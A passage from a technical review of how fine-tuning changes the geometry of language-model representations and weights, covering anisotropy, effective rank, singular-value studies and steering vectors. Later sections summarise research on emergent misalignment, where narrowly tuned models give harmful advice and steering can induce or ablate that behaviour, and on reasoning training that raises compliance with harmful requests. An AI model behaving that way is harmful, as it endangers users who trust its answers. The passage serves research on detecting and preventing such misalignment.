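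The result also fits poorly with the idea that skewed token frequencies cause anisotropy, which predicts more of it after SFT than after reinforcement learning. But Tülu's SFT data mixes many kinds of task and conversation, so its answers were less uniform than that prediction assumes. Li and colleagues' own theory allows either expansion or contraction during SFT, depending on how far the learning has progressed. In their linear toy model, trained with the usual prediction loss, each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its current size. Expansion followed by contraction appears if some classes are more common than others and the features have fewer dimensions than there are classes. When they removed either condition, the contraction disappeared. SFT on a language model meets both conditions.

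They compare DPO to contrastive training because its loss has the form of a contrastive loss with a single negative example. The analogy is loose because the DPO loss, unlike the contrastive loss for encoders, contains no hidden states and so has no term for the shape of the cloud.

Li and colleagues also connect the geometry to behaviour. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than the DPO model did when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. They suggest that the contraction reflects a narrower range of solutions. They also argue that the expansion during SFT makes models less robust to unfamiliar data, but their experiment varied the length of pretraining, not the amount of expansion. They fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on one set of conversations and found that longer pretraining improved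 the loss on similar conversations but not on a different set.

All the post-training evidence comes from one recipe applied to one base model, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. They checked that the pretraining phases also occur in intermediate layers, where people usually steer, but they report no such check for the Tülu stages. They also don't state which texts they used for the Tülu checkpoints, and effective rank depends on the input. Finally, their measure is centred, so it can't show whether SFT or DPO lengthened the common offset while evening out the spread.

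### Removing or keeping the dominant directions

A low effective rank would matter most for editing if the model relied mainly on its dominant directions. Li and colleagues tested whether pretrained models do by removing the leading principal directions of their representations, or keeping only those, and measuring accuracy on SciQ. Guessing among SciQ's four options would give an accuracy of about 0.25.

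| Model | Unaltered | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.219 | 0.317 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

In the pretrained models in the table, removing the ten directions with the most variance changed accuracy by about one point at most, while keeping only those ten reduced it to chance or below. In the tuned encoders, by contrast, the 68 strongest of 768 directions were nearly enough for the task the models had been trained on. A tuned generative model may therefore not behave like the pretrained models, since fine-tuning might move task information into its dominant directions too.

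The result may also depend on the task. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. For each prompt, Guda took the output vector of the token the model was about to predict and found that it was nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance. This fits the argument that variance and readouts are separate. But when Guda removed the component along that vector and then disrupted the remaining highest-variance directions during generation, the text changed immediately. Disrupting the directions with the next-highest variance changed the text only several tokens later. An edit may therefore preserve multiple-choice accuracy while noticeably altering free text.

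### How training changes the weights

Weight matrices offer another way to compare models before and after training, because they don't depend on a choice of input text. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as $W_0 = U\Sigma V^\top$. Each singular value $\sigma_i$ is the gain with which the matrix turns an input direction $v_i$ into an output direction $u_i$. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, expressed training updates in these coordinates:

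$$P = U^\top (W_1 - W_0)\, V$$

The diagonal entries of $P$ strengthen or weaken existing connections between input and output directions. The off-diagonal entries connect an input direction to different output directions, which Qi and colleagues call rotation. If the matrix isn't square, part of the update can lie outside these coordinates, and they call this part routing.

They analysed 12 training chains on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, covering SFT, DPO and several reinforcement learning algorithms. At every step, the singular values before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. They then rebuilt each trained model without the diagonal part of its update. For 24 of the 25 steps that had improved the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by at least a point, the rebuilt model scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained one.

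The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 400 times larger. Without the diagonal part, it lost 20.3 points. The rebuilt model wrote "Wait" about 172 times per response instead of 46, and often kept changing its approach without giving an answer.

The general result is less surprising than it looks, because the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds only one in 4,096 entries. An update with no preferred structure would put about 0.02% of its squared size there, so deleting the diagonal would hardly matter. The experiment shows that training rarely works by rescaling singular values, but leaves open whether training tends to produce any particular kind of rotation.

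Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, reached what looks like a different conclusion. They found that RLVR left the singular values nearly identical and rotated the leading singular subspaces only slightly, while SFT rotated those subspaces far more and visibly shifted the singular values. They measured rotation by the angles between the leading subspaces before and after training, and the shift in singular values by

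$$\text{NSS} = \frac{\|\sigma(W_1) - \sigma(W_0)\|}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|}$$

### Reconciling the two weight studies

Much of the disagreement comes from the measures used. Cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling of the singular values, and Qi and colleagues report that large diagonal updates closely resemble such scaling. The cosine is also insensitive to differences in shape. A flat list of singular values and one that falls linearly to zero have a cosine of about 0.87, because both lists contain only positive numbers in descending order. A cosine of 0.9999 can accompany a normalised shift of 1.4%, even with no change in overall scale.

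| | Qi and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of change in singular values | Cosine of the two lists | Normalised shift |
| Result if every singular value grows by 5% | 1 (no change) | 0.05 |
| Treatment of rotation | Effect on benchmark scores of keeping only rotation and routing | Angles between leading subspaces |
| Main finding | Both SFT and RL gains survive without rescaling | SFT rotates and rescales more than RLVR |

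The findings on rotation are compatible because Qi and colleagues asked which part of an update produces the improvement, whereas Zhu and colleagues asked how far the leading directions move. SFT and RLVR can both improve a model mainly through rotation even if SFT rotates the leading directions much further.

Differences between the models explain less. Both studies include Qwen models of similar sizes, and both cover the distillation of DeepSeek-R1 into the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues measured one of their largest spectral changes in that model, but its cosine still exceeded 0.9999. Short reinforcement learning runs can't be the whole explanation either, because Zhu and colleagues included one of more than 3,000 steps. They also compared SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-14B that started from the same base model and had similar mathematics scores.

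They did not match the size of the updates, however, and SFT usually makes larger ones. By their count, it left between 0.6% and 18.8% of stored weights unchanged, against 36% to 92% for RLVR. Learning rates often differ as well. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, for example, used a rate 50 times higher for training on a teacher's answers than for reinforcement learning. A standard bound that Zhu and colleagues use in their theory shows why size matters. If $\gamma_k$ is the gap between the $k$-th singular value and the next, the largest angle $\theta$ between the old and new leading subspaces satisfies

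$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|W_1 - W_0\|_2}{\gamma_k}$$

A larger update can therefore rotate the leading directions further even if it is not concentrated on them. The measured angles support the claim that SFT rotates these directions more, but they do not by themselves support the claim that its update is concentrated on them.

Zhu and colleagues have better evidence for the stronger claim in the case of reinforcement learning. When they repeated RLVR but trained only the half of the weights that contribute most to the leading singular directions, learning slowed markedly. Training only the other half, plus the small-magnitude weights, closely reproduced ordinary RLVR with about 70% of the parameters in total.

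The bound also affects how to read changes in individual singular vectors. If two singular values are almost equal, a tiny update can rotate their vectors by a large angle. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares the output matrices of base and instruct models. In Gemma-2-2B, the leading singular vectors were nearly identical before and after tuning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several vectors shifted from brackets and punctuation to Turkish, Korean and English words. This shift could reflect a real reorganisation of the vocabulary, or a rotation made possible by small gaps between singular values. Either way, instruction tuning doesn't change the output matrix in the same way in every model family.

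### From weights to hidden states

The singular values of a layer's weight matrix $W$ alone don't determine the effective rank of the hidden states. If the layer's inputs have covariance $C$, its outputs have covariance $WCW^\top$, whose effective rank also depends on how the singular directions of $W$ line up with the dominant directions of $C$.

Suppose the inputs have a variance of 10,000 along one axis and 1 along the other, and $W$ multiplies the first axis by 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged. Both outputs then have a variance of 1, and the effective rank is 2, the maximum. Rotating the input directions of $W$ by five degrees, without changing its singular values, mixes a little of the high-variance input axis into the direction that $W$ does not shrink. The output variances along the new principal axes become about 78 and 0.013. The effective rank falls to 1.002, while the cosine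 between the old and new singular values is exactly 1 and the normalised shift is 0.

Conversely, rotating the output of one matrix and undoing the rotation in the next changes the singular vectors but not the network's function. Zhu and colleagues used such changes to test whether the structure of the pretrained weights determines where reinforcement learning makes its updates. In the altered layers, the updates overlapped with those from an unaltered run only at chance level, while the overlap stayed high in the other layers. The changes don't affect the hidden states in the residual stream.

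Zhu and colleagues found that DPO, like RLVR, barely changed the weight spectra of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In Tülu, however, DPO and RLVR moved the effective rank of the hidden states in opposite directions. These measurements come from different models, so the comparison is indirect, but it gives no reason to treat stable weight spectra as evidence of stable activations.

### Reproducing reward training with added vectors

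Cai and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, then tested how much of the improvement they could reproduce by adding steering vectors to the original models' hidden states without changing the weights. They added one vector to the output of each of several layers, using the same vector for every token and input. They trained these vectors to make the original model's predictions match those of its reinforcement-learned version. In Qwen3-4B, 16 layers received vectors, for a total of 40,960 trained numbers, or about one for every 100,000 parameters in the model. In tests of five models on mathematics, science, code and instruction following, the vectors recovered more than 85% of the improvement on most tasks.

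Adding a constant vector shifts the mean of a layer's hidden states but does not change their centred covariance, so most of the benefit of RLVR is available without directly changing the spread at the layers where the vectors are added. The contraction that Li and colleagues measured could therefore be a side effect of reward training rather than the source of its gains.

Later layers are nonlinear, so they could still turn a shift of the mean into a change of spread. Cai and colleagues checked this in Qwen3-4B by inserting vectors at one layer at a time and measuring the hidden states one layer later. For insertions in the lower and middle layers, the 20 leading principal directions kept almost the same orientation and captured almost the same variance, and the mean moved only a little relative to its length. For insertions near the output, the leading directions rotated more and the mean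 moved further, although the captured variance changed only modestly. The vectors also worked less well there.

The small relative movement of the mean is weak evidence, however, because dividing by the length of the original mean makes any shift look small in a model with a large common offset. The orientation and variance of the leading directions are more informative, but the 20 measured directions, out of 2,560, leave out the long tail of the spectrum, which affects effective rank.

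The trained vectors also lay mostly outside the original model's dominant directions. Only 1% to 2% of their squared length was in the top tenth of its principal directions, where a random vector would have 10%. When Cai and colleagues confined the vectors to the top 30% of directions, accuracy barely improved. They also trained a series of vectors, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones at every layer. On science questions, the first reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0%. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with random directions that different steering vectors can have similar effects, because each of these vectors changes the behaviour by itself.

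In their last experiment, they tracked how much of the change in hidden states during reinforcement learning fell into the top tenth of the original model's directions. In stable runs, the share stayed well below 10%. In runs that later collapsed, it rose before the scores visibly fell. Removing the part of the training gradient that pointed along these directions prevented the collapse for 2,000 steps. Removing the parts along middle, low-variance or random directions did not prevent it, so the benefit doesn't come just from weakening the gradient.

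This does not necessarily conflict with the falling effective rank in Tülu. If RLVR acts outside the dominant directions, it could add variance there and raise the effective rank, but a change that depends on the input could also cancel existing variation there and lower it. Cai and colleagues measured where the shift lies, but not which of these effects it has. They also monitored layers at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth, while Li and colleagues tracked Tülu's last layer.

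### Comparing base and instruct models directly

A simpler test would compare the random-pair cosine of a base model and its instruct version, at the same layers and on the same prompts. There appear to be no published comparisons of this kind for current generative models. Most published values cover only the base model or only the instruct version.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 base models on sentences in ten languages and also counted the principal components needed to capture 98% of the variance. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, measured ten instruct models on unrelated questions. The table shows selected results from both.

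| Model | Version | Random-pair cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-4.5B | Base | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | Base | 0.95 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | Base | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Base | 0.99 | 2 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | Instruct | 0.79 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Instruct | 0.88 | not reported |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Instruct | 0.98 | not reported |

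The models, texts and treatment of tokens all differ, so this comparison does not show that tuning lowered the cosine. Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each question, which by itself tends to raise the cosine.

The base models show that a cosine near one doesn't require fine-tuning and that the cosine indicates little about spread. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same cosine, but OPT needs 3,477 of its 4,096 directions to capture 98% of the variance, while Qwen3 needs two. OPT comes close to the theoretical cloud with a large offset and even noise.

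When cosines are this high, rounding can hide a large change. In that simple cloud, a cosine of $c$ means the squared length of the offset is $c/(1-c)$ times the variance around it. This ratio is 99 for a cosine of 0.990 and 999 for 0.999. If fine-tuning raised the ratio tenfold from 99, a table with two decimals would show 0.99 before and 1.00 after. Park and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting $1-c$ and dividing differences in cosine by it. A difference of 0.01 then becomes 0.05 in Aya-Expanse-8B but 0.48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

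### Distortions from chat templates and first tokens

Instruct models normally receive their input in a chat template, which surrounds the user's text with fixed instructions and markers. These shared tokens can raise the cosine between the hidden states of different prompts without any change in the model. Suppose the averaged hidden states of two unrelated questions have a cosine of zero, and the average over the template tokens is perpendicular to both and has the same length. If the template supplies half the tokens, the averages over the full prompts have a cosine of 0.5. Park and colleagues therefore used only tokens from the question. Measuring only the last token, as Li and colleagues did, doesn't avoid the problem if every prompt ends with the same marker.

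The first token causes a different distortion. In many generative models, the hidden state at the first position is a much longer vector than the others, whatever the token is. If one token in 30 is a first token, all first tokens have the same hidden state, and that state lies 39 times as far from the other tokens' mean as those tokens typically do, then a single direction accounts for 98% of the total variance. Such an outlier could explain why two components are enough for Qwen3-8B. The effect on the random-pair cosine is much smaller, because cosine does not depend on vector length and only about 6% of random pairs contain exactly one first token.

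Together, the two distortions can make training appear to raise effective rank when it hasn't. If someone measures the base model on plain questions, the first word of each question occupies the outlier position and dominates the variance. In the chat format, a template marker takes that position, so measuring only the question excludes the outlier and makes the instruct model's effective rank appear much higher.

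The choice of prompt still matters when these tokens are left out. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares Gemma-2-9B with its instruct version. The two models had similar activations at corresponding depths on web text, but their later layers differed much more on prompts that test instruction following. A comparison on web text alone could therefore miss most of what instruction tuning changed.

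Guda compared base and instruct models on structured sets of prompts and found that tuning sharpened the organisation of the high-variance directions near the predicted token but didn't increase their effective number. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the rising effective rank in Tülu, because Guda counted directions with the participation ratio (the quantity behind IsoScore), which depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. The method also limits the main group of directions to 12, so it might miss a wider spread in the tail.

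The chat template is hard to match across base and instruct models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The base model has no chat template, so it received plain text, while the instruct model received the same wording inside its template. This controls for phrasing but still gives the two models different inputs.

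A fuller design would run both models on both formats. Comparing the models on identical plain text would show the effect of training, and comparing the two formats within the instruct model would show the effect of the template. Results for the base model in the chat format would need more caution, because it may never have seen the template's special markers during pretraining.

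## Case studies of narrow fine-tuning: when training adds one strong direction

In narrow fine-tuning, all the examples share one subject or behaviour, such as bad medical advice or documents that repeat a false fact, whereas broad post-training, such as the Tülu stages, covers many kinds of task. Researchers often train models narrowly to study how an unwanted trait arises. Several groups have found that this training changes hidden states largely along a single direction.

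We can write the change for one input as

$$h_{\text{tuned}} = h_{\text{base}} + b + e$$

where $b$ is the average change over all inputs and $e$ is the remainder, which averages zero. The vector $b$ only moves the common offset, so if $e$ is negligible, the effective rank and IsoScore stay the same. The random-pair cosine can still move either way. Take a cloud with an offset of length 3 and a total variance of 1. Adding a vector of length 1 raises the cosine from 0.90 to 0.94 if it points along the offset, and lowers it to 0.80 if it points the opposite way.

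### Adapters that behave like a steering vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained LoRA adapters on Gemma 3 12B for tasks that require the model to infer something its training data never state. In one task, the model was trained to pick the risky option in many scenarios, then asked to describe its own attitude to risk. An adapter on a single layer often did as well as adapters on every layer.

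Wang and colleagues then recorded the vectors that a single-layer adapter added to 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these 40 vectors had an absolute cosine close to 1, although a rank-64 adapter could have used 64 directions. The vectors therefore lie along one line, but they can differ in sign and length, which absolute cosine ignores. As a stronger test, they replaced the adapter with one fixed vector computed from its outputs. In early layers, this reproduced much of the adapter's effect on a task about unnamed functions, but less reliably. Fixed vectors trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on all tasks except a backdoor task, where both methods failed the generalisation test.

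A common offset in the hidden states may help an adapter add nearly the same vector to every token. The product $BA$ has no constant term, so it can do this only if its inputs have something in common. In the example cloud, which has 4,096 dimensions, the component of the hidden states along the offset averages 3, with a standard deviation of 0.016. A rank-one adapter whose output depends only on this component would add almost the same vector to every token.

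### Traces of the training data in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, estimated this average change directly. They ran 10,000 web texts through a model before and after narrow fine-tuning, took the hidden states at the middle layer, and computed

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_i \big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\big)$$

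for each of the first five token positions $j$. To interpret $\bar\delta_j$, they inserted a scaled copy into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat each token, and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. They also used it as a steering vector while the tuned model answered ordinary chat requests.

The tests covered 33 models, fine-tuned from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. Depending on the kind of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 predicted tokens were relevant to the training domain. Steering made the answers resemble the training data. For example, when the model trained on risky financial advice was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

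A GPT-5 agent that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general training objective for 91% of them, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the results.

Minder and colleagues also replaced each tuned hidden state's component along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's. In all three models, this increased the loss on the training documents. In two of them, it also reduced the loss on web text, so the edit weakened the trained behaviour while improving unrelated predictions. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the loss on web text rose slightly, but replacing other directions had a similar effect.

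The traces are weaker when the training data are more varied. Adding one web text for every ten training documents weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the objective. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the model also learned the false facts less well when the data were mixed. Ordinary chat tuning left few or no traces.

The average difference $\bar\delta_j$ can be readable even when individual differences vary widely, so these measurements don't show that the change is nearly constant. The ratio of $\|\bar\delta_j\|^2$ to the average squared length of the individual differences would show whether it is. Later positions also tended to carry less information, so the shift at the first five tokens may not represent the layer as a whole.

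### A direction for emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, using rank-32 LoRA adapters on 336 weight matrices. The tuned model gave misaligned but coherent answers to general questions 18.8% of the time. To find a direction behind this behaviour, they subtracted the tuned model's mean hidden state on aligned answers from its mean on misaligned ones at each of the 48 layers. Adding this difference at one middle layer of the original chat model made as many as 50% of its answers misaligned.

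The ablation tests used a version of the model with only nine rank-one adapters. Removing each layer's own direction lowered the model's misalignment rate from 11.25% to zero, and removing a single direction from every layer lowered it to 1%. Removing a direction taken from this medical model also lowered the misalignment rate of a model trained on extreme-sports advice, from 20.2% to 4.5%.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that the similarity extends to individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked the heads by how far each moved the hidden state towards that version's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. When they replaced the outputs of each version's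 top five heads with those of the original model, misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version, 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial and 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports. Coherence did not fall, though the test used only nine prompts.

A shift $b$ common to misaligned and aligned answers cancels when we take the difference between their means, so this mean difference is not the same as the vector that training adds. This may partly explain a surprisingly low cosine that Soligo and colleagues found. They trained a model with a single rank-one adapter, which can write only along one vector, and that vector had a cosine of 0.04 with the mean difference at the same layer. They suggest that both vectors contain the relevant direction along with much noise, and that their effects converge in later layers, where the resulting changes had a cosine of 0.42.

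Soligo and colleagues therefore measured a contrast within one tuned model, not the shift in the offset between the two models or the change in overall spread.

### When the direction does not transfer

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of training data and found that the directions agree for only some of it. The cosines below are averages over layers. The aesthetic data express unpopular tastes, and "as code" means the same content rewritten as programming tasks.

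| Model | Training data compared | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

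In the OLMo model trained on medical advice, ablating the model's own direction reduced misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The common offset could explain this increase. Ablation without mean-centring also shifts every hidden state by the same vector, so removing the wrong direction can act like steering. Repeating the test with mean-centred ablation would show whether the offset caused the increase.

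Li, Dai and colleagues also found that the tuned models behaved worse on prompts whose hidden states in the base model were closer to the average for the training prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer, so the relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker. The pattern still shows that the training affects some prompts more than others. This could be because the shift itself varies between prompts, or because the shift is constant but later layers respond to it differently depending on the prompt.

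In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared how fine-tuning shifted the hidden states of training and evaluation prompts in 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The two sets of shifts had similar directions. One test reconstructed each evaluation shift from the mean and principal components of the training shifts. Because the reconstruction includes the mean, a shift common to all prompts could produce a high score on its own. They measured how the shifts were distributed, but not whether the tuned hidden states became more or less anisotropic.

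The stability of these internal patterns is uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the behaviour depends on superficial features of the data, such as response length, and finds only limited evidence for consistent internal signatures. The evidence for a shared direction is strongest for models trained on similar kinds of advice.

### Concentrated changes are easier to undo

If fine-tuning spreads its change evenly over $k$ directions, an edit that removes one direction can eliminate $1/k$ of the squared change, or all of it when $k = 1$. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore add a strong direction, as the hypothesis predicts, and still make an edit along that direction more effective.

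This applies to edits that target the trained behaviour. The misalignment experiments mostly checked coherence, so they provide little evidence about other side effects. They also don't show whether steering for an unrelated trait, such as politeness, becomes less precise after narrow training.

### Blocking directions during training

Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, removed unwanted directions during training instead of afterwards. They found the principal components of the differences between a tuned model's hidden states and the original's. They then read texts with high and low values on each component and picked the components that seemed related to misalignment, such as those active on text about crime or violence. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model while projecting these directions out of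 its hidden states, which also blocked the gradients along them. The finished model runs without the projection.

When the training data was insecure code, this reduced misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Removing random components or the top ones worked less well, so the directions in which training changes the hidden states most are not necessarily the ones that cause misalignment. Principal component analysis also normally subtracts the mean first, which leaves the constant shift $b$ out of the components, so they describe only the varying part $e$. Minder and colleagues found the method of limited use against the traces they had measured.

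Later experiments by Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the offset affects how the method works, since setting a component to zero causes the same kind of shift. To separate the effect of this shift from that of blocking the gradients, they tested each alone. Changing the activations gave most of the benefit in one of the two models but none in the other, where blocking the gradients gave most of it.

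The researchers then replaced the projection, which zeroes the component along the chosen directions, with a fixed vector based on the average of that component. Subtracting this vector, which produces the same shift as zeroing does on average, reduced misalignment in the first model, but the second model required adding it. In both cases, the vector had to be three to five times larger to achieve nearly the full effect of the projection. A likely explanation is that pushing a model towards misalignment during training leaves less misalignment for it to learn, and that zeroing pushes the two models in opposite directions.

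### Reasoning training and a safety direction

Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

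The safety direction is the difference of means from compliance to refusal, and the reasoning direction is the difference of means from incorrect to correct solutions. Both were computed in each model before training. After whitening to remove similarity that came only from anisotropy, the cosine between them was negative from layer 10 onward in the smaller model and from layer 4 onward in the larger one. It averaged about −0.13 in the layers identified as the location of the decision to refuse, and reached −0.75 near the output of the larger model.

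The whitening is incomplete because Zhu, Zhao and colleagues estimated each covariance from 600 hidden states, which can vary along at most 599 of the 2,048 or 3,584 dimensions. They added 0.001 to the variance in every direction to make the matrix invertible. As a result, the directions in which the sample did not vary receive the greatest weight, 1,000 per unit of squared length. The cosine may therefore depend heavily on parts of the two vectors about which the sample contains no information.

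They measured how far training moved the hidden states along the safety direction. In the larger model, all the selected layers shifted away from refusal, with an average shift of −7.08. In the smaller model, the layers shifted in different directions and the average was close to zero, even though compliance with harmful requests had doubled. An average shift along this direction therefore can't explain the result in both models.

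They then added a penalty on the squared shift to the training loss. This reduced harmful compliance to 10.0% and 11.3%, but also somewhat reduced performance on graduate-level science questions. In the smaller model, penalizing seven layers failed because the shift persisted in later ones, so they extended the penalty to 14 layers. The original problem did not appear in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5-14B, or when they trained the smallest Qwen model on a different mathematics dataset.

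The two directions come from the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not cause their overlap. The study supports the idea that overlap between directions causes side effects, but it did not test whether fine-tuning increased anisotropy.

### Intruder dimensions in LoRA weights

Fine-tuning can also add strong directions to the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. They call a singular vector $y_j$ of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

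$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. An intruder need not lie outside the space the original vectors span. A vector spread evenly over 4,096 of them has a cosine of only 0.016 with each. LoRA produced intruders among the ten leading singular vectors of RoBERTa and LLaMA2-7B, while full fine-tuning almost never did.

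Shuttleworth and colleagues linked these intruders to forgetting, meaning worse performance on the pretraining data or on unrelated tasks. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, they scaled the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Scaling down original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse. But LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning on a single task, so the absence of intruders doesn't mean that training preserved the model's other abilities.

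Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when intruders appear. Suppose training adds a rank-one matrix of strength $\theta$ in a random orientation to a square matrix with singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_p$. A new leading singular value separates from the rest when $\theta$ exceeds roughly

$$\bar\theta = \left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}\right)^{-1}$$

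with $z$ slightly above $\sigma_1$. For a large matrix of independent random numbers, this threshold is half the largest singular value.

Across 18 adapters, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of the matrices. Assigning every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold gives 83%, which weakens this evidence. However, that median is available only after measuring the thresholds, and it can't rank matrices by risk. The prediction also separated matrices with intruders from those without, with an average score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

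Some models developed intruders far more often than others. With rank-256 adapters, intruders appeared in none of OLMo-2's adapted matrices but in 91% of Mistral-7B's. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's share to 27%. Full fine-tuning spread the update over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the update's strongest new direction typically stayed below 1% of the threshold.

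Xie and Alanwar also tested whether intruders do more harm than other changes of the same size. In Mistral, they strengthened the update only in matrices above the threshold or only in those below it, keeping the total size equal. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. In Qwen and Llama, the harm differed by a factor of only about 1.5. Counting intruders is not enough to predict such effects, because a layer with few intruders can still hold a large share of the update along them (*VeFA*, 2025).

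These studies measured weights, not the offset or spread of hidden states. An intruder with singular value $\sigma$, input direction $v$ and output direction $u$ contributes $\sigma(v^\top x)\,u$ to the output for an input $x$. If the inputs have mean $m$ and covariance $C$, this contribution has

$$\text{mean } \; \sigma\,(v^\top m)\,u, \qquad \text{variance along } u \; = \; \sigma^2\, v^\top C v$$

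If an intruder's input direction $v$ aligns with the mean of the inputs, the intruder therefore mainly shifts the mean of the outputs, much like a steering vector. If $v$ aligns with a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, the intruder increases the outputs' spread along $u$. If the inputs have almost no component along $v$, even a large intruder barely changes the hidden states.

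## Steering the same model before and after fine-tuning

In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, presented at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned models to reduce social bias. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. They hypothesised that fine-tuning had made the latent space more anisotropic and so entangled unrelated behaviours, making steering less precise, but their abstract reports no measurement of anisotropy.

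This explanation needs separate evidence that fine-tuning increased anisotropy and that anisotropy caused the side effects. Fine-tuning doesn't always increase anisotropy, since the effective rank of Tülu's hidden states rose during SFT and DPO. Anisotropy alone also doesn't produce side effects, which depend on how much the steering vector overlaps with the readouts of other properties.

### How the starting point affects a bias comparison

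Raedler and colleagues also warned that aggregate scores can hide side effects. The benchmark StereoSet shows how this can happen. As *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) explains, it offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation of the same text. Its combined score is

$$\text{lms} \times \frac{\min(\text{ss},\,100-\text{ss})}{50}$$

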